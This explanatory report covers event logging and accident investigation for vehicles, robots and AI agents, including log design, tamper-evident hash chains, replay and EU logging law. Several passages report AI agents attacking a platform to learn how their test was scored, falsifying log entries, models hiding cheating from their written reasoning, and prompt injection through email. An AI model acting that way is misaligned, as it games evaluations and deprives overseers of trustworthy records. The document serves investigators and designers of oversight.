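Accuracy has risen quickly since 2025. *FALAT* (2026) describes a method that finds the decisive step in 46.0% of failures from algorithm-generated systems, but only 29.1% of those from hand-crafted ones. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) have a model map which earlier steps each step took information from, then trace suspicious steps forwards and backwards. With the best of three models, their method identified the right agent in 72.3% of Who&When's failures and the right step in 52.7%.

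Deng and colleagues also tested it on 300 text cases from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, and found the right step in 80.3%. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro consists of 12,326 runs that succeeded until researchers inserted one error into each. Inserting the error makes the correct answer certain, but it also seems to make the error easier to spot. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, the same model with the simplest method, reading everything at once, found the right step in 17.9% of cases on Who&When and 69.7% on Who&When Pro.

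*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found one reason. Two of the text systems in Who&When Pro record the agents' reasoning. In one, the reasoning stops right after the inserted error in 310 of 311 runs, so a rule that picks the last step with any reasoning is right 99.7% of the time without using the text. In the other, a simple program that counts words in one step at a time finds 95% of the errors. Models trained on the first system's labels scored nearly 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning after the error.

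This criticism applies less to Deng and colleagues, who used models without such training. Untrained models lost at most 9 points in the same test. Still, the result of 52.7% on naturally occurring failures is a better guide to real investigations than 80.3%. That accuracy is too low to let an AI model close an investigation, but the model could reasonably suggest where a person should look first. In Deng and colleagues' tests, the method named a step within three of the correct one in 71.7% of Who&When's failures. Imperfect diagnoses can also help to repair a system. When Deng and colleagues fed the method's diagnoses into a program that writes lessons for agents, accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the program's usual feedback.

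EchoLeak would probably be harder than these tests, which contain mistakes rather than attacks. A model that searches the log of a prompt injection also processes the attacker's instructions and might follow them.

### Why written reasoning is imperfect evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text is often the most revealing part of a log. When Xu and Gao removed it from the runs of one system, three untrained models' accuracy at finding the faulty step fell by 42 to 46 percentage points. Ezell and colleagues mention OpenAI models that wrote about cheating on a task before doing it.

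But a model's written reasoning may not describe the process that produced its action. In the Tempe crash, the logged object class and predicted path were values that Uber's software used to plan its route. A model's written reasoning has no such fixed role in producing its actions, and Ezell and colleagues cite research showing that it sometimes differs from what actually determined the answer. Training can make this worse, because a model that developers penalise for writing about cheating may learn to cheat without writing about it.

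A logged sentence such as "the user wants me to collect these files" would support one of the two explanations for Copilot's cognitive error, that the model mistook the email for a request. It wouldn't prove it, since the model might have taken the same action after writing quite different text. Stronger evidence would come from running the same version of the model on the stored input many times, with and without a label clearly marking the email as outside material. If the label stopped most of the leaks, confusion about the source would be the better explanation.

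#### The records in METR's investigation

Outside investigators rarely get to see such reasoning. An exception is a report by the independent research group METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigators' main sources were more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted to a shared message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual runs that included the agents' actions and raw reasoning.

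They used these to establish that about 1,200 agents had communicated, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' reasoning suggested that the attack's main purpose was to learn how the software scored their test, rather than to steal the answers. It also showed agents recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. A list of network connections could have revealed the attack, but probably not why the agents carried it out.

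The records lacked a small part of the agents' communication, and METR had to reconstruct the message board's time stamps. METR could not explain why many runs ended at the same point on 12 July. In about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had falsified some entries, for example by making the log show a different command from the one that ran. Because the transcripts were so long, the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

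### What European law will require

OpenAI invited METR in, and no law specified which records OpenAI had to provide. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants, to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that their makers and the organisations using them can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. Articles 19 and 26 will require these makers and organisations to keep the logs they control for an appropriate period of at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

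Six months is much better than 30 days, and would have covered the whole time between Aim's discovery of EchoLeak and its publication. But the Act sets few requirements for what the logs must contain. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result.

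These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. Even then, the duties probably wouldn't cover an ordinary office assistant, because the Act classifies systems largely by their purpose. They would cover a similar agent that an employer used to rank job applications, where an applicant could try to hide instructions in a CV much as an attacker could in an email.

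Standards bodies are working on the details that the Act leaves out. ISO, the international standards organisation, says that ISO/IEC 24970 describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems. An information model sets out which kinds of entry a log contains and how they relate. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that the standard reached its final draft in spring 2026. ISO has since listed it as "under publication". CEN, the European standards body, listed June 2027 as the planned date for a European edition (*prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, 2025).

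A companion draft, CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), is meant to help companies comply with the Act. According to VDE, a German engineering association, the draft separates changes inside a system, such as its performance or data, from changes outside it, such as its users or surroundings. The draft also covers logging for monitoring after sale and the information about logs that the instructions for use must include.

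Under this draft, companies identify the events to log through their own risk management. This is sensible for rules that must cover systems as different as CV screening and medical devices, but a company that has never considered hidden instructions in an email may not log which parts of the model's input came from outside.

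## What the cases imply for the design of a log

A company that decides for itself what to log will tend to overlook failures it has never imagined. Past failures help to correct for that, and the recording or reporting went wrong at quite different points:

| Case | Did the system record what mattered? | For long enough? | Did the data survive? | Could outsiders read them? | Did the right people hear of it? |
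|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air 610 | Yes in flight; no readings from the sensor's installation test | Yes, 19 flights | Yes | Yes | The previous crew left out the worst symptoms |
| Tempe | Yes, including predicted paths | Yes | Yes | With Uber's help | Yes |
| San Antonio | Gaze and braking, but no detections | No, 5 s of gaze | One module saved nothing | Mostly through Ford | Ford heard after two weeks |
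| Philadelphia | Mostly | No, 2 s of detections | Mostly | Mostly through Ford | Ford heard after a month |
| Key Largo | Yes | Yes | By luck | Not for five years | Tesla said it had no complete file |
| San Francisco | Yes | Yes | Yes | With Cruise's help | Two reports left out the dragging |
| EchoLeak | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No | One public sentence |

Uber and Cruise recorded almost all the data an engineer could want. Cruise's failure came later, when it filled in a form, and recording more data elements would not have prevented it. In Key Largo, a complete file existed within minutes of the crash, but outsiders could not access it. The two Ford cars needed sturdier recorders that covered a longer period. The evidence missing from the Lion Air case belonged in the paperwork of a repair shop and a hangar, so no recorder on the aircraft would have captured it.

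The table probably makes recorders look more reliable than they are, because a crash that leaves no usable record seldom gets a long public report, so few people study it. Even so, four of the seven cases had a good record of the machine's behaviour, and in two of those the problem was getting the record to the people who needed it. The design of a log also has to cover how the record reaches those people.

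### Starting from the questions

General Motors let spare memory decide how much its early recorders kept. The investigator's questions are a better starting point. For the delivery robot that hit a parked car, each question calls for a different kind of data:

| Question | Kind of data | Data elements |
|---|---|---|
| What did the sensors measure? | Inputs | Lidar points, camera images, wheel speeds |
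| How did the software interpret that? | Internal state | Detected objects, confidence, predicted paths, mode |
| What did it choose? | Decisions | Planned path, rejected paths and their risk scores |
| What did it order? | Commands | Demanded speed, steering and braking |
| What did the machine do? | Actuator response | Measured speed, wheel angle, motor current |
| What did people do? | Human actions | Operator's joystick inputs, alerts shown, takeovers |
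| What was running? | Versions | Software, neural network, settings, map, calibration |

An element is worth recording if two different faults would look alike in the log without it. For example, without the demanded speed, a planner that ordered 5 km/h and a motor that ignored an order to stop would leave the same record. The log can omit the temperature of the grocery box if nobody can think of two faults that it would help tell apart.

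The seven kinds apply to AI agents with little change. An agent's inputs are the full text it received, with the source of each part. Its commands are tool calls, and the response to each is what the tool returned.

### Giving every value one meaning

An empty field can mean that nothing happened, that someone had switched the function off, or that the recorder had lost the signal. Ford's BlueCruise module had a subtler version of this problem. According to the NTSB, when the module found no vehicle within 150 metres, it stored "no vehicle" as the distance but "moving" as the type, because "moving" was the default. In the Philadelphia record, eight consecutive samples from 2.0 to 0.6 seconds before impact have the type "moving", but only the first two refer to an actual car. Anyone who plotted the type column alone would think the Ford was following traffic until just before it hit the Elantra.

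For 0.8 seconds after the impact, the recorded speed kept changing while the other main values stayed the same. Those values may have been steady, or the log may have repeated old measurements. A counter that increases with each new measurement would show which happened.

A status field for automatic emergency braking could avoid most of these ambiguities with eight codes:

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
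| 0 | Status unavailable |
| 1 | Car does not have the function |
| 2 | Disabled by the driver |
| 3 | Disabled by a fault |
| 4 | Not triggered: no hazard detected |
| 5 | Not triggered: hazard detected with too little confidence |
| 6 | Braking requested |
| 7 | Brakes confirm that they are acting |

Eight codes fit into three bits. Ford's airbag modules usefully distinguished "disabled" from "not requested", but they could not distinguish code 4 from code 5.

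### Periods, rates and triggers

Suppose a recorder samples 100 signals ten times a second at four bytes each. Thirty seconds take

100 × 4 × 10 × 30 = 120,000 bytes, or 120 kB.

That is only 4 kB a second, so the recorder doesn't need a trigger for ordinary signals. It can keep all of them for days, as a flight recorder does, which mostly removes the argument over whether five or 20 seconds is enough. Images and raw sensor data have much higher rates. *Data Authorisation and Validation in Autonomous Vehicles* (Alhabib and Yadav, 2024) gives 20 to 40 MB a second for a self-driving car's cameras and 10 to 70 MB for its lidar, or 30 to 110 MB together. *Boxi* (2025) describes a sensor suite for research robots that falls in that range, recording about 25 GB in ten minutes, or 42 MB a second.

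| Record | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 100 signals, 30 s | 4 kB × 30 | 120 kB |
| 100 signals, 24 hours | 4 kB × 86,400 | 346 MB |
| One camera around an event | 14 s × 10 × 200 kB | 28 MB |
| One camera, one image a second, 10 hours | 36,000 × 200 kB | 7.2 GB |
| Raw camera and lidar data, 30 s | 30 × (30 to 110 MB) | 0.9 to 3.3 GB |
| Raw camera and lidar data, 10 hours | 36,000 × (30 to 110 MB) | 1.1 to 4.0 TB |

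These figures dispose of some objections about cost but not all of them. Memory is no reason to leave out the status of the automation, or the images around a crash. It is a good reason not to keep every lidar point from every trip. The complaint that an airbag module has little room may well be true of the airbag module, but the computer that runs the automation already handles camera images and is the natural place for this data. Sending data home is slower than storing it. Over a connection of 5 megabits a second, 28 MB take

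28 × 8 / 5 ≈ 45 s,

and a wrecked car may not have 45 seconds. The cost of testing a recorder doesn't shrink with the size of its files, so makers are on firmer ground there.

Triggers therefore matter mainly for images and raw data. A sensible set includes contact, hard braking (TRL's 0.5 g), a short time to collision, a takeover by a person, an abandoned trip, and a lasting mismatch between two sensors. These triggers would have captured the taxi's near miss with the cyclist. A trigger based on time to collision works only if the software has detected the obstacle, but a person who sees an obstacle the software missed can still set off the triggers for hard braking and takeover.

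Even this set can't catch a robot that brushes past someone without slowing or registering contact. Recording one image a second throughout the shift is a cheap backup. A taxi at 40 km/h travels 11 metres between images, so nobody could reconstruct the movements precisely, but an operator who receives a complaint the next day could at least see whether a cyclist was there. However, filming a street all day seriously intrudes on privacy, so an operator might reasonably decide against it and accept that there will be no images of some failures.

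The sampling rate should follow from the shortest event that matters. Cruise's car stood still for 0.05 seconds before it dragged the woman, and a recorder would need

1 / 0.05 = 20

samples a second to be sure of catching that stop. Doubling the rate of all 100 signals is one answer. Writing a time-stamped entry whenever the wheels stop or start is a better one, since it costs a few bytes and gives the exact moment. Cruise's case also argues against a fixed period after the trigger. Recording should continue until the machine has stood still for, say, 30 seconds.

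### Synchronising the clocks

At 74.7 mph, the speed of the Ford in San Antonio, a car covers 33.4 metres a second. If its clock differs from that of a roadside camera by half a second, anyone who combines the two records will misplace the car by

33.4 × 0.5 ≈ 17 m.

That is more than three car lengths, enough to make a driver who braked in time look late. Such errors build up easily. A quartz clock that is off by 20 parts per million, an ordinary tolerance, drifts by half a second in

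0.5 / 0.00002 = 25,000 s,

or about seven hours. To place the Ford within half a metre, the clocks would have to agree to within 0.5 / 33.4 = 0.015 seconds. The delivery robot, at 1.4 metres a second, could tolerate an error of 0.36 seconds.

GPS time is accurate enough for both machines, but Lange and colleagues point out that someone can forge the signal, so a second time source is worth having. The ethical black box, the robot recorder that Winfield and colleagues propose, stores both its own time and the robot's in every entry about the robot. If the two clocks drift apart, an investigator can measure the difference and correct for it.

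The recorder should also number its entries in order and log every correction to its clock. Otherwise a two-second correction during a crash could make the braking appear to come before the hazard. People should record times with the same care. The police report on the Philadelphia crash gives the time as 3:20 a.m. and the car's data give 3:16, a four-minute difference that could matter when checking whether the driver was on the phone.

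### Reserve power and missing data

A crash can cut the recorder's power just when it has most to save. Suppose the recorder draws 5 watts and writes 50 MB a second. The seven seconds of images already in its buffer come to 14 MB, which take 0.28 seconds and 1.4 joules to save. Recording for seven more seconds takes 35 joules. A capacitor of C farads that discharges from 12 to 6 volts supplies

½ × C × (12² − 6²) = 54C joules,

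so the first job needs about 0.03 farads and the second 0.65, before counting the camera's own power. The designer may decide that the second capacitor is too big or too expensive. In that case the recorder should at least save what it already has, starting with the signals, since 120 kB take only about two milliseconds. A copy of the signals in a second module would add further protection. In San Antonio, the driver-monitoring module saved its data although the BlueCruise module did not.

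A log should also let its users detect missing data. Thirty seconds at ten samples a second should produce 300 numbered rows, so software can report that rows 212 to 224 are missing without any information about the crash. A regular "heartbeat" entry, which shows only that the machine is on and working, distinguishes an hour without events from a recorder failure. Lange and colleagues would also record sensor overload, interference, and breaks in electrical continuity.

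The ethical black box has a summary record with the number of stored entries and the times of the oldest and newest. Software should check these values, since the sample in the draft standard is dated 20 April 2022 but gives 1 May as the time of the newest entry.

Gaps in a log are best found before anything goes wrong. One of Ford's telematics programs delivered entries for the Philadelphia trip, but the other delivered none. A server that compared the two might have flagged this as a recording fault. Makers could also trigger a test recording at every service and have someone read it.

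### Altered entries and absent ones

Investigators need to know that nobody has edited the log. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and in practice any change to the data changes the code. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, n, entryₙ).

*aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for controlling what AI agents may do, uses such a chain for its audit log. If someone deletes entry 41, the numbers jump from 40 to 42, and the hash stored in entry 42 no longer matches the entry before it. Someone with full access could still rewrite the whole chain so that it matched again. Storing the latest hash where the operator can't change it guards against this. Doing so once a minute for ten hours, with a common 32-byte hash, takes 600 × 32 bytes, or about 19 kB. A digital signature adds proof of which device wrote an entry, and *NovaFabric* (2026), which packages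 the runs of AI agents as evidence, adds a time stamp from a trusted outside service.

The draft standard for the ethical black box provides much less. Its checksum can reveal accidental damage, but it isn't cryptographic, so anyone who edits an entry can calculate a new one. The draft also specifies a 64-bit code but allots it eight hexadecimal characters, which hold only 32 bits.

A hash chain protects only the entries that reach it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in a log kept by an agent's own software. The hash chain flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) acknowledges this limit and excludes completeness from its design goals. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) adds that people who rely on an operator-run log still have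 to trust the operator.

For AI agents, the recorder should sit between the agent and its tools, where the agent can't bypass it or edit its records. Agents in the attack on Hugging Face did falsify some log entries. For physical machines, a second observer can keep a record that the machine doesn't control. *Blockchain-inspired Event Recording System for Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Meamari and Shen, 2018) proposed that nearby cars also record a crash, and that other cars in the area check the data. If one car records its speed as 20 mph and three nearby cars record a higher speed for it, its speed sensor is probably at fault. The scheme fails on an otherwise empty road, where the only recorders are those in the crashed cars.

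These methods would hardly have helped in San Francisco, because Cruise's data were intact and the omission was in its report. They might have helped a good deal in Key Largo. If the car had deposited the hash of its crash file with an outside body on the evening of the crash, the plaintiffs would have known from the start that the file existed.

### Retention, access and privacy

How long data is kept can depend on its size and sensitivity. The delivery robot's operator might keep signals for six months and routine images for a week. At 7.2 GB a day, a week of images takes about 50 GB per camera. An operator should keep anything connected with a crash, complaint or reported flaw until the case is closed, and should suspend deletion as soon as any of these is reported.

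Deleting entries would normally break a hash chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by encrypting private content and calculating the chain from digests of the content rather than from the encrypted copy. When the retention period ends, the system erases the encrypted copy and logs the erasure. The content is then unrecoverable, but anyone can still verify that the entry existed and what the system decided. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts content by default and lets the operator disclose single events. An investigator could receive the entries for the 14 seconds around the moment a door was dented without seeing the rest of the robot's log for that day.

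To use a log, outsiders need a published definition of every element, a reading tool they can get, and an index of files that someone other than the maker can search. The system should also record who opened which file. In Cruise's case, such a record would have shown which employees had watched the full video by the time the company spoke to regulators.

### Replay and why it can fail

Replay means running the software again on its recorded inputs. Besides the raw sensor data, engineers need the same software, settings and map, the software's state when the recording begins, and the seeds for any random numbers. If the robot had already been tracking the parked car for four seconds when the recording began, the software may interpret the car differently in a replay that starts with an empty memory.

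Timing is harder to reproduce. Robot Operating System 2 (ROS 2), a popular framework for robot software, lets a robot's programs run separately and send each other messages. *One Behavior, Out of Order* (Huang, Khodabandeloo and colleagues, 2026) explains that the result can depend on how the computer schedules those programs, so the same inputs can produce different behaviour on another run or another machine. Suppose the robot's planner starts every 100 milliseconds and uses the latest list of objects. On the street, the list that included the car door arrived three milliseconds late, so the planner used the old one. When engineers replay the same inputs on a faster office computer, the list arrives in time, the robot stops, and they conclude that nothing is wrong.

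There are two ways round this. The recorder can log which message each program read and when, and the replay can then impose the same order. Or developers can make the software deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same behaviour. Huang and colleagues do this by having every program read its inputs and write its outputs at fixed times. *RSLCPP* (2026) instead puts all the programs into one process that handles events in a controlled order. Its repeated simulations matched to the last bit, including in a test of 100 runs of a program that calculates a vehicle's position from lidar data. This is experimental evidence rather than a proof, and handling events one at a time slows down a complex simulation. *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca* (2026) notes that RSLCPP also has to cut off any component that it doesn't run itself.

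A deterministic simulator produces the same run every time, but that run may differ from what the robot did. If the robot ran ordinary ROS 2 on the street, the list may have arrived late there but arrive on time in every replay. Engineers can check for such differences by comparing the replay with the logged internal state. If the log contains "plastic bag, confidence 0.7" and the replay gives "car, confidence 0.9", the replay has diverged from the original run.

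Replaying a log through repaired software can establish when the new version would have started to brake. If it brakes earlier than the old version did, the robot would no longer have been where the later lidar scans were recorded, so everything after that point has to come from a simulation or a calculation.

A replay of an AI agent's run should use the logged results of its tool calls, because calling the tools again might repeat an action such as sending an email. If another company hosts the model, the exact version may also be unavailable by the time anyone investigates.

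### Testing a log with a staged accident

A log can satisfy every item above and still be unusable in an investigation. RoboTIPS, a British research project, set out to test whether investigators could use a robot's log by staging accidents with real robots and volunteers. Winfield and colleagues write that the project planned three accidents, one each with an assisted-living robot, an educational toy and an autonomous vehicle. The team also expected each field to need its own black box standard.

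The recorder under test was the ethical black box. The draft standard from Winfield and colleagues requires data to flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that the recorder can't affect the robot's behaviour. One record identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a person responsible for it, with contact details, which would have helped the owner of the dented car. The draft also suggests using the recorder to help a robot explain its actions when a user asks, but notes in a footnote that this would break the one-way rule.

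The project first tried out the witnesses' part in an investigation. *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics* describes the online interviews it used. Participants played witnesses to the aftermath of Rose's fall, the fictional kitchen accident, and later had to recall it. In July 2022 RoboTIPS staged a full accident in Bristol with a Pepper care robot, five volunteer actors and two investigators.

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-documented test, which took place in February 2024. In the scenario, a warehouse worker called Paul wears a powered exoskeleton that helps him lift boxes. He gets into a scuffle with his supervisor, Mike, who falls. Later Paul is lifting alone when the exoskeleton stops responding, and a box hits him in the face. Except for the volunteer playing Paul, the actors knew only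 their own parts, and the investigators knew only what type of robot was involved. The recorder was meant to store 12 values once a second. Six were the position, torque and temperature of each elbow. The other six were readings of electrical activity in the arm muscles and the resulting decisions to move the elbows. Because of an unplanned fault that day, the recorder received no muscle readings.

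The investigators could not establish whether Paul had pushed Mike. The log showed no arm movement during the scuffle, but without the muscle data they had little confidence in that. The low sampling rate is another reason for doubt, since a quick shove can begin and end within a second.

The investigators did much better with the second accident. Every value in the log dropped to zero as Paul fell, and they correctly concluded that the exoskeleton had lost power, which the organisers had arranged. The paper calls the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence", but it also notes that a fault in the recorder could produce them. Paul's account that the frame froze supported the investigators' conclusion. In the debriefing, someone suggested adding a heartbeat entry to distinguish a power loss from a recorder fault in future.

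The volunteers also had trouble understanding the log. They wanted a tool that could plot values over time or animate them, and they wished the team had included an exoskeleton expert. They thought they should have read the data before interviewing witnesses, to ask sharper questions, but they also saw a risk in reading the data first, because a log can be persuasive while recording only part of what happened.

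One staged accident with two investigators, a single day and a fault as plain as a power cut can't show that the recorder is good enough for harder cases, so it would be useful to repeat the exercise with a misclassified object or a badly calibrated sensor. Staged accidents have a great advantage over real crashes because the organisers know the true cause and can score the investigators' answer. A maker could test a log the same way before releasing a product, by secretly causing a fault, giving the log to someone who didn't build the machine, and comparing their conclusion with the true cause.

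### The open questions in San Antonio

Applied to the Ford that hit the stationary Honda, the design would have addressed most of what investigators could not establish:

| Open question | Data that would address it |
|---|---|
| Did the radar or camera detect the Honda? | Every tracked object, with each sensor's confidence, including detections too weak for braking |
| Did the car warn the driver of a collision? | The request, and confirmation from the display and the loudspeaker |
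| How long did he look away in the last 37 s? | Gaze direction throughout the trip |
| What was on the centre screen? | An entry for each change of screen |
| When did the car ahead swerve round the Honda? | Tracked objects in all lanes, and images |
| Were the Honda's lights on? | Detailed images from 7 s before impact |
| Why did the BlueCruise module save nothing? | Its supply voltage and the start and end of each save, stored in another module |

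The fifth question concerns a Chevrolet whose driver changed lanes just in time. She estimated that she saw the crash in her mirror 5 to 15 seconds later. Her lane change could have warned the Ford's driver if he had been watching, but the NTSB thinks it may have happened while he was looking away, during the same glance that set off the alert 8 seconds before impact. Investigators could have checked this with the Chevrolet's track and the Ford driver's gaze on the same clock.

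Storage would not have stood in the way. A hundred tracked objects at 20 bytes each, ten times a second for 37 seconds, take

100 × 20 × 10 × 37 = 740 kB,

and the 100 ordinary signals add 148 kB. With 28 MB of images from the front camera, the whole record comes to about 29 MB. The images would begin with the Ford about 234 metres from the Honda, on a straight, lit road.

The same design would have helped with the single photo of the Ford's driver, in which his left eye looks closed and his right eye half open. One frame isn't enough to tell a blink from drowsiness. The recorded glances suggest that he was awake, and a few more frames would probably have confirmed it.

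None of this data is certain to have survived, because nobody knows why the module failed. A second copy in another module and backup power would protect against the most likely causes, but not against a fault in software that both modules share. No log in the Ford could show what its driver was doing on a second phone that wasn't connected to the car, or whether the Honda had broken down, run out of fuel or stopped because its driver was drunk.
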